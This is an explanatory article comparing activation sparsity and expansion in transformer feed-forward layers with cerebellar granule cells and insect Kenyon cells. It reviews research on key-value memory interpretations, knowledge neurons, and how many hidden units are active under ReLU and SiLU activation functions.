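# Activation sparsity in transformer feed-forward layers compared with cerebellar granule cells and insect Kenyon cells

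## Feed-forward layers, granule cells and Kenyon cells

Activation sparsity means that only a few units in a neural network are active for any one input. Researchers have found it in transformers, the artificial neural networks behind today's large language models, and in parts of animal brains, including the cerebellum and the mushroom body. The cerebellum helps vertebrates coordinate movement, and the mushroom body stores associative memories in insects. All three circuits contain an expansion layer, which has many more units than inputs. These units are the hidden units of a feed-forward layer in the transformer, granule cells in the cerebellum and Kenyon cells in the mushroom body. Signals spread out over this layer and then converge again. Neuroscientists have had a theory of what the expansion achieves in brains since about 1970, but how much of it applies to transformers is an open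 question.

### The transformer's feed-forward layer

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer takes this vector, called the residual stream, as input and adds its output to it. Attention layers move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers, also known as MLPs, work on one token at a time. They widen the token's vector, apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate of the widened vector, and narrow the result back to the original width. Each coordinate of the widened vector is called a hidden unit.

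Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, write the operation as

f(x) = V·σ(Kᵀx)

where x is the input vector, K and V are tables of learned weights, and σ is the nonlinear function. In T5-Base, a Google language model, x has 768 coordinates and the layer has 3,072 hidden units, so K and V together hold about 4.7 million weights. Hidden unit i first takes a weighted sum of all 768 coordinates, using column i of K. The function σ in these experiments is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. A unit whose sum is −1.3 therefore contributes nothing, while a unit whose sum is 2 adds twice its own output vector, column i of V. The layer's output is the total of these contributions. Hidden units do not influence one another within the layer. T5-Base has 24 such layers, 12 in its encoder and 12 in its decoder, each with its own weights.

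Many current models depart from the conventional fourfold widening. They use gated layers, in which one projection of the input multiplies another (SwiGLU is a common version). A gated layer has three weight matrices instead of two. To keep the total number of weights the same, designers must make each matrix a third smaller, which reduces the widening from 4 to about 2.7. An input of 768 coordinates would then feed 2,048 hidden units.

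### From mossy fibres to Purkinje cells

Most input reaches the cerebellum through mossy fibres. Some carry signals from muscles, joints and skin. According to *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?* (Diedrichsen and McDougle, 2026), many in humans come from the pontine nuclei, a brainstem relay that receives branches from most of the roughly 40 million axons descending there from the neocortex. A mossy fibre branches and has swellings along its length, called rosettes, each of which excites a cluster of granule cells. Granule cells are tiny, and humans have about 50 billion of them, more than half of all the neurons in the brain. Each has only four or five short dendrites, and each dendrite ends in a claw that grips a single rosette.

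The axon of a granule cell rises to the surface of the cerebellum, splits into a T and runs along the fold as a parallel fibre. It passes through the flat, fan-shaped dendrites of several hundred Purkinje cells, the only output cells of the cerebellar cortex. Marr (1969), in *A Theory of Cerebellar Cortex*, assumed about 200,000 parallel-fibre synapses on each Purkinje cell in the cat. Diedrichsen and McDougle put the human figure at about a million. Every Purkinje cell also receives a climbing fibre, usually just one, whose firing changes the strength of the parallel-fibre synapses and so acts as a teaching signal. Golgi cells limit the activity of granule cells by inhibiting them, and the transformer's formula contains no counterpart to these cells.

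### From projection neurons to output neurons

In the fruit fly *Drosophila*, olfactory receptor neurons that carry the same odorant receptor send their axons to the same glomerulus, one of 51 small knots of tissue. A few projection neurons lead from each glomerulus to the mushroom body. Li, Lindsey and colleagues traced the wiring in one fly from electron-microscope images in *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* (2020). They counted 126 projection neurons entering the main input region of the mushroom body and 1,927 Kenyon cells on one side of the brain. A Kenyon cell has six claws on average, each holding the ending of one projection neuron, and it fires only when several of its inputs are active together. A single large inhibitory neuron, APL, dampens the whole population much as Golgi cells dampen granule cells.

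Kenyon cell axons run in parallel into the lobes of the mushroom body, where they connect to very few output neurons. Aso and colleagues (2014) report 34 of these cells, of 21 types, in each hemisphere in *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection*; the later wiring study added twelve types. Dopamine-releasing neurons signal reward or punishment to the lobes. When dopamine arrives while a Kenyon cell is active, its synapse onto the local output neuron generally weakens.

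Li, Lindsey and colleagues call the core architecture strikingly similar to that of the cerebellum. *Representation learning in cerebellum-like structures* (Rudelt, Mikulasch and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes a common design on which distantly related animals have converged, including the clawed dendrites and shared inhibition.

### How large is the expansion?

The expansion ratio is the number of units in the expansion layer divided by the number of inputs. Published values for the cerebellum range from about 3 to 200, mostly because researchers count different things as an input. Kawato, Ohmae and colleagues (2020), in *50 years since the Marr, Ito, and Albus models of the cerebellum*, count each mossy fibre in the human brain once. Billings, Piasini and colleagues (2014), in *Network Structure within the Cerebellar Input Layer Enables Lossless Sparse Encoding*, stained slices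 of rat cerebellum and counted rosettes. The table gives the published ratios for the human and the rat, and ratios calculated from published counts for the others.

| Circuit and species | What counts as an input | Units in the expansion layer | Expansion ratio | Inputs per unit | Outputs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer, T5-Base | 768 coordinates | 3,072 hidden units | 4 | 768 | 768 coordinates | Li, You and colleagues |
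| Whole cerebellum, human | about 250 million mossy fibres | about 50 billion granule cells | 200 | 4–5 | 15 million Purkinje cells | Kawato and colleagues |
| Surroundings of one Purkinje cell, cat | about 7,000 mossy fibres | 200,000 granule cells | about 29 | 4.5 | 1 Purkinje cell | Marr |
| Patch of granule cell layer, rat | rosettes, 660,000 per mm³ | granule cells, 1.9 million per mm³ | 2.9 | about 4 | outside the patch | Billings and colleagues |
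| Mushroom body, fruit fly, one side | 126 projection neurons | 1,927 Kenyon cells | about 15 | about 6 | 34 output neurons | Li, Lindsey and colleagues; outputs from Aso and colleagues |
| The same, by odour channel | 51 glomeruli | 1,927 Kenyon cells | about 38 | about 6 | 34 output neurons | as above |

The low figure for the rat and the high one for the human are partly reconcilable, because all the rosettes of a mossy fibre carry the same signal and a count of rosettes therefore includes that signal many times. *A Theory of Cerebellar Function* (Albus, 1971) gives the number of granule cells both per rosette and per mossy fibre, using the same anatomy. About 20 granule cell dendrites meet at a rosette and the average granule cell has four dendrites, so there are five granule cells per rosette. One branch of a mossy fibre forms 20 to 50 rosettes or more, so there are at least 100 to 250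 granule cells per fibre.

Marr's figure is based only on the different fibres that can reach a given Purkinje cell. That cell's 200,000 granule cells have about 900,000 claws in total. Marr estimated that each fibre that reaches the cell does so by about 150 separate paths, which gives 6,000 fibres, and he raised this to 7,000 to allow for fibres at the edges. The estimate is uncertain. Tyrrell and Willshaw (1992) used 13,000 fibres in a full-scale computer simulation of the same unit, which lowers the ratio of granule cells to fibres to about 15.

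The fly's numbers are firmer, but they vary between animals. In *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024) counted 2,597 and 2,580 Kenyon cells on the two sides of a second fly's brain, compared with 1,917 in the first fly. With around 130 projection neurons, the second fly's ratio is about 20. *Complete Connectomic Reconstruction of Olfactory Projection Neurons in the Fly Brain* reports roughly twice as many projection neurons as light microscopy had suggested, so older ratios also need care. About 8% of Kenyon cells receive mainly visual input, and leaving them out lowers the first fly's ratio from 15 to 14. The Simons Foundation's *When Less Is More* (2017) cites the Columbia theorist Larry Abbott, who puts what he calls the "expansion ratio" at about 20 for both the cerebellum and the mushroom body.

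None of these studies compares its ratio with the transformer's 4, but Marr's way of counting gives the closest equivalent. In T5-Base, each output coordinate of a feed-forward layer draws on all 3,072 hidden units, which draw on 768 inputs. For a Purkinje cell, the equivalent ratio is the number of granule cells that connect to it divided by the number of different fibres that supply them, which is between 15 and 29. By this count, the biological expansion is perhaps four to seven times as large as T5-Base's, and the difference from a typical gated layer is larger still. The narrowing that follows differs more, because a feed-forward layer returns to its original width, whereas the fly's roughly 2,000 Kenyon cells connect to only a few dozen output neurons.

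### Expansion recoding

Marr and Albus independently arrived at the same explanation for the great number of granule cells. Marr called a small subset of the active mossy fibres a codon, and proposed that each granule cell fires when its own codon is active. If two inputs each activate L fibres, W of which are common to both, and a codon consists of R fibres, then the inputs share about (W/L)ᴿ of their codons when W and L are large. With codons of size four, two inputs that overlap by 80% share only 41% of their codons, and two that overlap by half share 6%. Similar inputs therefore become much less similar in the granule cell layer, and a Purkinje cell can learn to respond to one and not the other by adjusting its synapses. The scheme works only if few granule cells are active at a time, because otherwise a Purkinje cell soon runs out of unused synapses. Marr proposed that Golgi cells keep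 the number down.

Albus named the process "expansion recoding". He modelled the cerebellum on the perceptron, an early artificial neural network in which a layer of fixed connections feeds a layer of adjustable ones, and argued that the recoding lets Purkinje cells tell more patterns apart and learn them faster. Marr expected the climbing fibre to strengthen the synapses that were active with it, whereas Albus expected it to weaken them. Experiments by Masao Ito and others later found weakening, as Kawato and colleagues recount. The recoding has been much harder to test, because granule cells are so small and tightly packed that it is difficult to record from single ones. Diedrichsen and McDougle judge that the theory has held up well in broad outline, but that direct evidence for the recoding is only now appearing.

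### Active units and features

The active fraction, which neuroscientists call the coding level, is the share of units in a layer that are active for one input. A hidden unit with ReLU is active if its output is above zero. For a cell, "active" usually means firing in response to a stimulus. The active fraction is well below one half in both T5-Base's feed-forward layers and the fly's Kenyon cells.

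A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is French". A language model plausibly needs far more features than it has dimensions, in which case it cannot give each feature its own dimension. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition is the use of these slightly overlapping directions to represent more features than there are dimensions. The overlap causes interference, because a feature that is present also produces a weak signal along the directions of other features.

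If the shared shape of these circuits implies a shared function, hidden units should do for a transformer what granule cells do in Marr's theory, which is to make similar inputs more distinct so that the next step can treat them differently. Half a century of work on the cerebellum might then help to explain superposition. The anatomy gives some reason to doubt this. A granule cell receives about four inputs, through connections that the classical theory treats as fixed, although Rudelt and colleagues review growing evidence that experience changes them. A hidden unit receives 768 inputs, and training sets the weight of each. Marr's codons are also arbitrary combinations of fibres, and his theory works whether or not any single codon means anything, whereas researchers who study superposition want to know which features a hidden unit responds to, and whether it responds to one or several.

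## How a feed-forward layer works as a key-value memory

Researchers often study which features a hidden unit responds to by treating the feed-forward layer as a memory with one entry per hidden unit. Each entry has a key, which is the unit's input weights (column i of K in the formula above), and a value, which is its output weights (column i of V). The layer compares its input with every key and returns a sum of the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) traces this reading to the inventors of the transformer. The algebra fits any network of this shape, whatever its weights, so the reading is informative only if the keys and values of a trained model hold something recognisable. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) tests whether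 they do.

### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the layer has four hidden units and the input is x = (2, 1). The match between the input and a key is their dot product, which is the product of their first coordinates plus the product of their second coordinates. ReLU sets negative matches to zero, and each unit contributes its value multiplied by its match after ReLU.

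| Hidden unit | Key | Match with (2, 1) | After ReLU | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0 | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (2, 2), and the residual stream becomes (2, 1) + (2, 2) = (4, 3). Two of the four units are active, so the active fraction is one half. (Real models also rescale the input first, and some add constants.)

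A language model turns such vectors into predictions by taking their dot product with an output vector for each token. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with output vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.8, 0.8). Value 1 alone scores highest for B, and value 2 alone scores highest for A. Their blend, (2, 2), scores 2 for A, 2 for B and 3.2 for C, so the layer's top prediction is C, which is not the top prediction of any of its four entries alone.

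A much simpler memory is possible in theory. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, construct a feed-forward layer with one key for each token in the vocabulary. The matching value holds the log probability of every possible next token. An incoming token matches only its own key, so the layer works as a lookup table. This needs as many hidden units as there are tokens in the vocabulary. The model that Geva and colleagues studied has a vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens but only 4,096 hidden units in each layer, so it has to combine entries rather than store one for each token.

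### What the missing normalisation changes

The memory network that Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2015 uses almost the same formula, with softmax in place of ReLU. Softmax raises e to the power of each match and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and add up to one. In the example, the four weights would be about 0.70, 0.26, 0.01 and 0.03, and the output would be (0.48, 0.68).

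The weights in a softmax memory have a fixed total, so a fifth entry would take some weight from the other four. Adding a fifth hidden unit to a feed-forward layer leaves the other units' contributions unchanged. If x doubles to (4, 2), the feed-forward output also doubles, to (4, 4). The softmax output moves to (0.24, 0.88), closer to the value of the best match, but it can never become longer than the longest value. For an input of (0, 0), the feed-forward layer outputs (0, 0), while a softmax memory would return the average of all four values.

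The exponential affects how precisely a memory retrieves one entry, but normalisation does not, because dividing by a total shrinks the wanted and unwanted values alike. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, calculate what happens when a memory holds N random key-value pairs and the input is exactly one of the keys. With ReLU, the ratio of noise (the other values) to signal (the right one), measured by squared length, is about N/(2d), where d is the number of input coordinates. A layer that widens its input fourfold has N = 4d, so the ratio is about 2. With the exponential, scaled as in attention layers, the noise is practically zero for an input of 768 coordinates.

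These figures are only a rough guide because trained keys are not random, but they suggest that a feed-forward layer is badly suited to retrieving one entry cleanly. The survey *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) reports the hypothesis that this imprecision encourages polysemantic memories, in which several unrelated facts share the same keys.

### How gating alters the key

SwiGLU has become standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). In such a gated layer, each hidden unit has two sets of input weights, a gate vector g and a second vector u, and its activation is

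Swish(g·x) × (u·x)

where Swish(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative z. Take a unit with g = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1). For the input (2, 1) its activation is 1.76. For (2, −1) it is −1.76, and the unit subtracts its value instead of adding it. For (−1, 1) the gate is nearly shut, but an activation of −0.27 leaks through.

The key of a gated unit is therefore a pair of conditions. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) give the example of a unit whose gate detects whether a verb should come next, while a second vector detects "review" as the likely next word. They found that in many units the two vectors are nearly at right angles yet seem to represent the same concept. They call this double checking. Identifying what a gated unit detects requires examining both its strongly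 negative and its strongly positive activations.

Gerstner and Schütze also compared the direction each unit detects with the direction it writes, in 12 models. In the early and middle layers, units tend to add more of the direction they detect, and in the last layers they tend to remove it. This differs from the everyday idea of a memory, in which "Ireland" retrieves something else, such as "Dublin". But related concepts may have similar directions, so a unit linking Ireland to Dublin could look much like one that merely strengthens its input, as Gerstner and Schütze note.

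### What the keys and values of a trained model hold

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with ungated ReLU layers and 65,536 hidden units in total, trained on WikiText-103, which contains more than 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. They picked 160 keys at random, ten from each layer. For each key, they tested every prefix of every training sentence (the first word, the first two words, and so on) and kept the 25 prefixes that most strongly activated the key's hidden unit. Graduate students in language processing looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

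The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the fragments matched at least one pattern. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were shallow. One key in the first layer, for example, responded to fragments that end in "substitutes". Patterns of meaning were more common from layer 10 upwards, and a key in layer 16 responded to text about television shows. A second test, with 1,600 keys, supported this difference between layers. Removing the last word of a fragment changed the activation more than removing the first, but removing the last word had less effect in the upper layers.

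Geva and colleagues interpreted the values by converting each one into a ranking of tokens, as in the worked example. They then compared the top token with the word that followed the text fragment that activated the key most strongly. The two matched in close to 0% of cases in layers 1 to 10, and the rate then rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. Chance would give 0.0004%, so keys and values are related, but far too weakly for a lookup table. A few key-value pairs do behave almost like lookup table entries. For one value in layer 15 whose top token is "part", the next word was "part" in 92% of the key's top 50 fragments, such as one ending in "owing in large". The near-zero rate in the lower layers is harder to interpret, because those layers may represent words differently from the final output, in which case the conversion fails.

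Geva and colleagues also measured how entries combine, using 4,000 fragments of text from outside the training set. Between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 units in a layer were active at a time, or roughly 400 to 2,000. (Later studies have found much lower fractions in some other models.) In every layer, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single unit in at least about 68% of cases. The true share of blended outputs is probably higher, since with so many units some will match the layer's prediction by coincidence. Where at least one unit did match, the predicted word was a very common one such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the text was shorter than five tokens in 43%. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model stores very frequent patterns in individual units and produces its other predictions by combining units.

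The layer's output is then added to the residual stream, but the layer's top prediction seldom becomes the stream's. In most cases the stream's top prediction stayed the same. When it changed, the new prediction usually came from combining the two, and neither the stream nor the layer had ranked it first.

A prediction therefore draws on hundreds of entries in each of 16 layers, and a typical entry has more than one pattern. This suggests that the units are polysemantic, although the figure of 3.6 patterns somewhat overstates this because patterns can be related. One key in layer 5 had one pattern of fragments ending in the word "press" and another of fragments about the press or news. The first pattern included both players who press a button and companies that receive bad press. Two of the key's top 25 fragments ended in "switched" and fitted neither pattern.

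### Do top examples overstate selectivity?

If 10% to 50% of units are active for a typical input, the average unit is active for 10% to 50% of inputs. In a training text of 100 million tokens, the average unit would therefore be active for at least 10 million fragments, and the students saw 25 of them. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) warns that looking at a unit's strongest examples encourages people to assume that those examples represent its general behaviour.

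The sentences that most strongly activate a coordinate can mislead people about what it represents. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the ten sentences that most strongly activated a given coordinate of the final output of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from a set of online questions asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events, and those from novels shared a third theme. People found patterns in 80% of the sets of top sentences for single coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of the sets of sentences picked at random. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction resemble one another.

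These were coordinates of a layer's final output, whereas a ReLU gives individual coordinates a special role among the hidden units. The result still weakens the first half of Geva and colleagues' evidence, since they used a single source of text and report no comparison with random directions. The problem affects their test of the values less, because nobody had to judge whether a pattern was present.

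*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly addresses this. Units that promote one specific next token should behave consistently across contexts, and the top examples in that study came from at least two different kinds of text. The study doesn't establish what such units do at moderate activations, which can mean something else. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded the output coordinates of several models as they processed labelled texts, including news stories. One coordinate in a Llama model had moderate activations for core science and technology stories but its highest activations for technology stories with a business angle, so anyone who read only the top examples would have misjudged it. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) likewise found that explanations written in a single pass miss some of a unit's meanings,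 and that grouping its activations first produces explanations that better predict its behaviour. Benchmarks discussed later compare hidden units directly with the features that sparse autoencoders find.

### Does a single unit hold a fact?

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Damai Dai and colleagues took the key-value reading further and argued that each fact, such as the capital of a country, can be traced to typically two to five hidden units. Their method for finding these units raises a unit's activation step by step from zero to its actual level and adds up the effect on the probability of the right answer. Suppressing the units it picked out weakened the fact in BERT's answers, and amplifying them strengthened it.

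Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. They identified a single unit in BERT for plural determiners, and found it with every noun they paired with "these" or "those". Suppressing this unit made plural words such as "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, which is not grammatically plural but often stands before plural nouns, so the unit seems to track which words occur together. Suppressing such units had a small effect, overturning at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. For facts, edits of this kind succeeded in 1.7% to 48% of cases, depending on the model and the collection of facts.

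Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of a feed-forward layer. It changed the targeted statement in more than 96% of cases, but the change did not carry over to equivalent statements. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, the model still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers hold "token expression patterns", which do not amount to knowledge.

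The capital example is stronger evidence against using the word "knowledge" than against the key-value reading. A key-value memory works in one direction, so an entry that leads from Canada to Rome need not lead from Rome to Canada. The toothache example is stronger evidence against the key-value reading, because a key for the concept should match both phrases.

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, disputes that the units found by this method store facts. He applied the method to 20 factual prompts in the last layer of GPT-2 Small and found many of the same units for nearly every prompt, which would be unexpected if each unit stored a particular fact. Setting each prompt's top 20 units to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. These units push the prediction towards common words like "the", which obscures the answer that attention has already supplied.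 The finding comes from one layer of one small model, and Balogh accepts that middle layers may promote correct answers. He also leaves open whether the original results in BERT reflect real storage.

The best recent evidence for single units comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. For each of 200 well-known people, places and other entities, they looked for the hidden unit in Qwen2.5-7B that responded most strongly and consistently to the name across different prompts. In 99% of cases, that unit was in the first six layers. They then flipped the sign of that unit's activation and made the activation larger. For 131 of the 200 entities, the model lost much of its ability to recall facts about the entity but otherwise remained intact. Doing this to the Obama unit reduced recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12 on their scale, while recall about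 Trump stayed at 0.996.

In a further test, the researchers replaced an entity's name in a question with "X" and artificially activated that entity's unit. The right answer was among the model's top five predictions in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's unit. The model could already answer these questions with the name in place, and the researchers chose the best activation strength for each entity, which inflates the result. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the six other models they tested.

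The units that Yona and colleagues found also differ from stored facts. The unit for Obama gives access to many facts about him, which presumably lie elsewhere in the network. Some units also seem to be polysemantic, or at least to depend on wording. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a unit, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, which is where the method reads the activation. However, the researchers mostly found the same unit when they misspelled Obama's name or wrote "Paris" in other languages.

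All of this is consistent with the view that feed-forward layers as a whole store facts. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites several studies in which the number of facts that trained models store grows with their size as fast as theory allows. In the idealised case that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, one unit would detect "Golden Gate Bridge" and a single strong weight would link it to "in San Francisco". In practice, features rarely line up with single units, so the link has to run through many weights, and the fact is stored in the layer but can't be assigned to any one unit.

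### Values and Purkinje cell synapses

A Purkinje cell adds up the activity of its granule cells, each weighted by the strength of its synapse, much as one output coordinate of a feed-forward layer adds up the hidden units weighted by one row of V. The studies of feed-forward layers above do not make this comparison, but Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, covered later, makes the link explicit. A granule cell's "value" is thus the set of its synapses onto Purkinje cells. Those synapses can only excite, so the cerebellum needs separate inhibitory cells to subtract, whereas a hidden unit's value can contain both positive and negative numbers. Golgi cells provide some of the competition that softmax has and the feed-forward layer lacks. In the theories of Marr and Albus, the climbing fibre changes only the synapses onto the Purkinje cell, so learning writes new values under fixed keys,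 while training a transformer adjusts keys and values together.

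## How many hidden units are active in trained transformers

Published active fractions for transformers range from under 1% to 100%, and Geva and colleagues found 10% to 50%. Some of this spread comes from real differences between models, especially in the nonlinear function their feed-forward layers use. The rest arises because researchers use "sparsity" to refer to different measurements.

### Three measures

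The most direct measure of activation sparsity is the share of hidden units whose output is exactly zero, and the remaining share is the active fraction. Functional sparsity is the share of activations that researchers can set to zero with little loss of performance, even if none of them is exactly zero. Both measures describe a whole layer's response to one input, and studies usually report an average over many inputs. A single unit's firing rate is the share of inputs for which that unit is active.

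Suppose a layer has eight hidden units and one token gives them the weighted sums in the first row below. The other rows show the units' outputs with ReLU and with SiLU, another name for the Swish function in SwiGLU.

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −1 | −3 | −6 |
| After ReLU | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
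| After SiLU | 5.99 | 2.86 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.01 |

With ReLU, three of the eight outputs are zero, so the active fraction is 63%. With SiLU, no output is zero, so the active fraction is 100%, although the two rows are nearly the same. In both rows, units 1 and 2 account for about 90% of the total magnitude. If the model works just as well with the other six outputs set to zero, its functional sparsity for this token is 75% with either activation function.

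The table does not give each unit's firing rate. The same five ReLU units might be active for every token, giving five units a rate of 100% and three a rate of zero, or all eight might take turns, each with a rate of 63%. The average rate is the same in both cases. But Marr's theory requires the set of active granule cells to distinguish one input from another, and a set that is the same for every input cannot do this.

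### Exact zeros in ReLU models

Zhengyan Zhang and colleagues reported sparse activations in transformers in 2021, and Li and colleagues then studied them much more widely in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*. Li and colleagues trained T5-Base to fill in missing stretches of web text and counted the nonzero outputs in all 24 feed-forward layers. About 50% of the hidden units were active at the start, because random weights produce about as many positive sums as negative ones. By the end of training, the average had fallen to 2.7%, or about 83 of 3,072 units, though the paper's abstract gives 3.0%. The fraction ranged from 1.1% in the sparsest layer to 12.0% in the densest. The training objective did not reward sparsity, and the fractions were almost the same on text from outside the training set.

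The effect also occurs in vision. ViT-B/16, an image-classifying transformer with layers of the same width, ended up with 6.3% of its units active. It normally uses GELU, a smooth function much like SiLU, but Li and colleagues switched it to ReLU to make zeros easy to count. The switch lowered its accuracy from 47.78% to 47.58% on a test with 21,000 categories.

A low average could result from a few units that are always active and many that never are. To check this, Li and colleagues ran about 410,000 tokens through a T5-Base model and recorded how often each unit in the first encoder layer was active. A few units were active for around half of the tokens, but 93.5% were active for fewer than one token in ten. Every unit was active for at least some tokens. The least active unit was active for about 0.001% of them, and 99% of units were active for more than 1%. Li and colleagues report similar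 results for the other layers.

Some other models have many dead units. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer language model with 32,768 hidden units per layer. For a single token, between 2.6% and 7.1% of a layer's units were active, similar to T5-Base. Over a batch of 8,192 tokens, 95.6% of the last layer's units were active at least once, but only 13.3% of the first layer's were. The small batch does not explain the difference from T5-Base, where nearly all first-layer units had firing rates above 1% and so would each be active about 80 times or more in 8,192 tokens.

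The first layer of Wild and Anderson's model is thus less selective than its active fraction of 4.1% suggests. About an eighth of its units account for all the activity, and these are active for 31% of tokens on average. In the last layer, where nearly every unit is active for some tokens, the average is 3%. The model seems not to need the unused units. Early in training, Wild and Anderson permanently held at zero every unit that was inactive in one batch, about 30% of the total. The model's final accuracy did not change, but performance collapsed when they silenced the same number of units at random.

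Li and colleagues found that larger models were generally sparser. When they widened only T5's feed-forward layers, the fraction of active units fell but their number rose. Deeper models were also sparser. In a 32-layer model, many of the middle layers had fewer than 1% of their units active, and no layer of the shallower models was that sparse.

### The effect of the activation function

Most current language models use SiLU or GELU. *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) treats SiLU, GELU and ReLU as versions of one formula, x·s(βx), where s is a smooth step from 0 to 1 and β sets its steepness. The formula gives SiLU when β is 1, comes close to GELU when β is 1.7, and approaches ReLU as β grows without limit. It turns all negative sums into exactly zero only in that limit.

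The choice of activation function greatly affects how many hidden units output zero. Mirzadeh and colleagues found 96% to 97% zeros in three OPT models, which use ReLU, compared with 1% in Falcon 7B, which uses GELU, and 0% in Llama 7B, which uses SiLU. They then switched Falcon and Llama to ReLU and trained both further on 30 billion tokens. The share of zeros rose to 94% in Falcon and 62% in Llama, while average accuracy on nine tasks fell from 66.8% to 65.2% in Falcon and from 68.4% to 67.1% in Llama. The weighted sums fed into the activation function hardly changed during this extra training, so many outputs had already been close to zero under GELU and SiLU.

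In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) compared ReLU and SiLU in gated models that they trained from scratch. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 94.8% of activations were zero with ReLU and 0.0002% with SiLU. The ReLU figure is partly due to dead units, whose gate weights had shrunk to less than a thousandth of the average size. A dead unit adds a zero for every token without making the layer more selective. When they trained with SiLU and switched to ReLU for the last 5% of training, the dead units disappeared and the share of zeros was 79.9%. The shorter time with ReLU may explain part of the difference.

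Researchers disagree about how much ReLU reduces performance. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and found very similar results with every activation function they tested. In Lomeli and colleagues' tests, ReLU scored 0.441 on average and SiLU 0.454. At 3 billion parameters the gap was wider, with ReLU at 0.486 and SiLU at 0.515. They nearly closed the gap by choosing at random between SiLU and ReLU for negative inputs during most of the training, then using ReLU alone at the end. The smaller model then scored 0.451 with 88.5% of its hidden activations at zero. ReLU's disadvantage may therefore come more from how it hampers training than from sparsity itself.

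### More data has opposite effects on ReLU and SiLU

Comparing the two functions fairly requires a functional measure. Luo, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsing Law*, look at what each hidden unit adds to the layer's output, which is a vector. They discard all contributions shorter than a threshold. Each layer has its own threshold, set so that the discarded contributions together make up the same fraction of the output's length in every layer. Luo and colleagues then raise this fraction until the model's perplexity on held-out text is 1% higher than before, and count the remaining units as active. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A value of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens.)

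By this measure, more training data makes ReLU models sparser and SiLU models denser. Luo and colleagues trained gated models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and fitted these curves, in which A is the active fraction and D is the number of training tokens in billions:

ReLU: A(D) = exp(−cDᵅ + b) + A₀

SiLU: A(D) = A₀ − c/Dᵅ

Both c and α are positive, so the first curve falls towards the limit A₀ and the second rises towards it. For the largest ReLU model in this range, the fitted values (c = 0.0009, α = 1.33, b = −3.89, A₀ = 7.8%) give an active fraction of 9.8% after 10 billion tokens and 9.2% after 100 billion. For the SiLU model of the same size (c = 0.54, α = 0.97, A₀ = 38.2%), the fraction rises from 32.4% to 37.6%.

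Across all five sizes, the limits were 6.1% to 7.8% for ReLU and 38.2% to 40.9% for SiLU, so the SiLU models spread their output over roughly five to seven times as many units. This gap is not an artefact of counting zeros, because the measure treats both functions alike. A further ReLU model, with 2.4 billion parameters and nearly 800 billion training tokens, had a limit of 6.5%.

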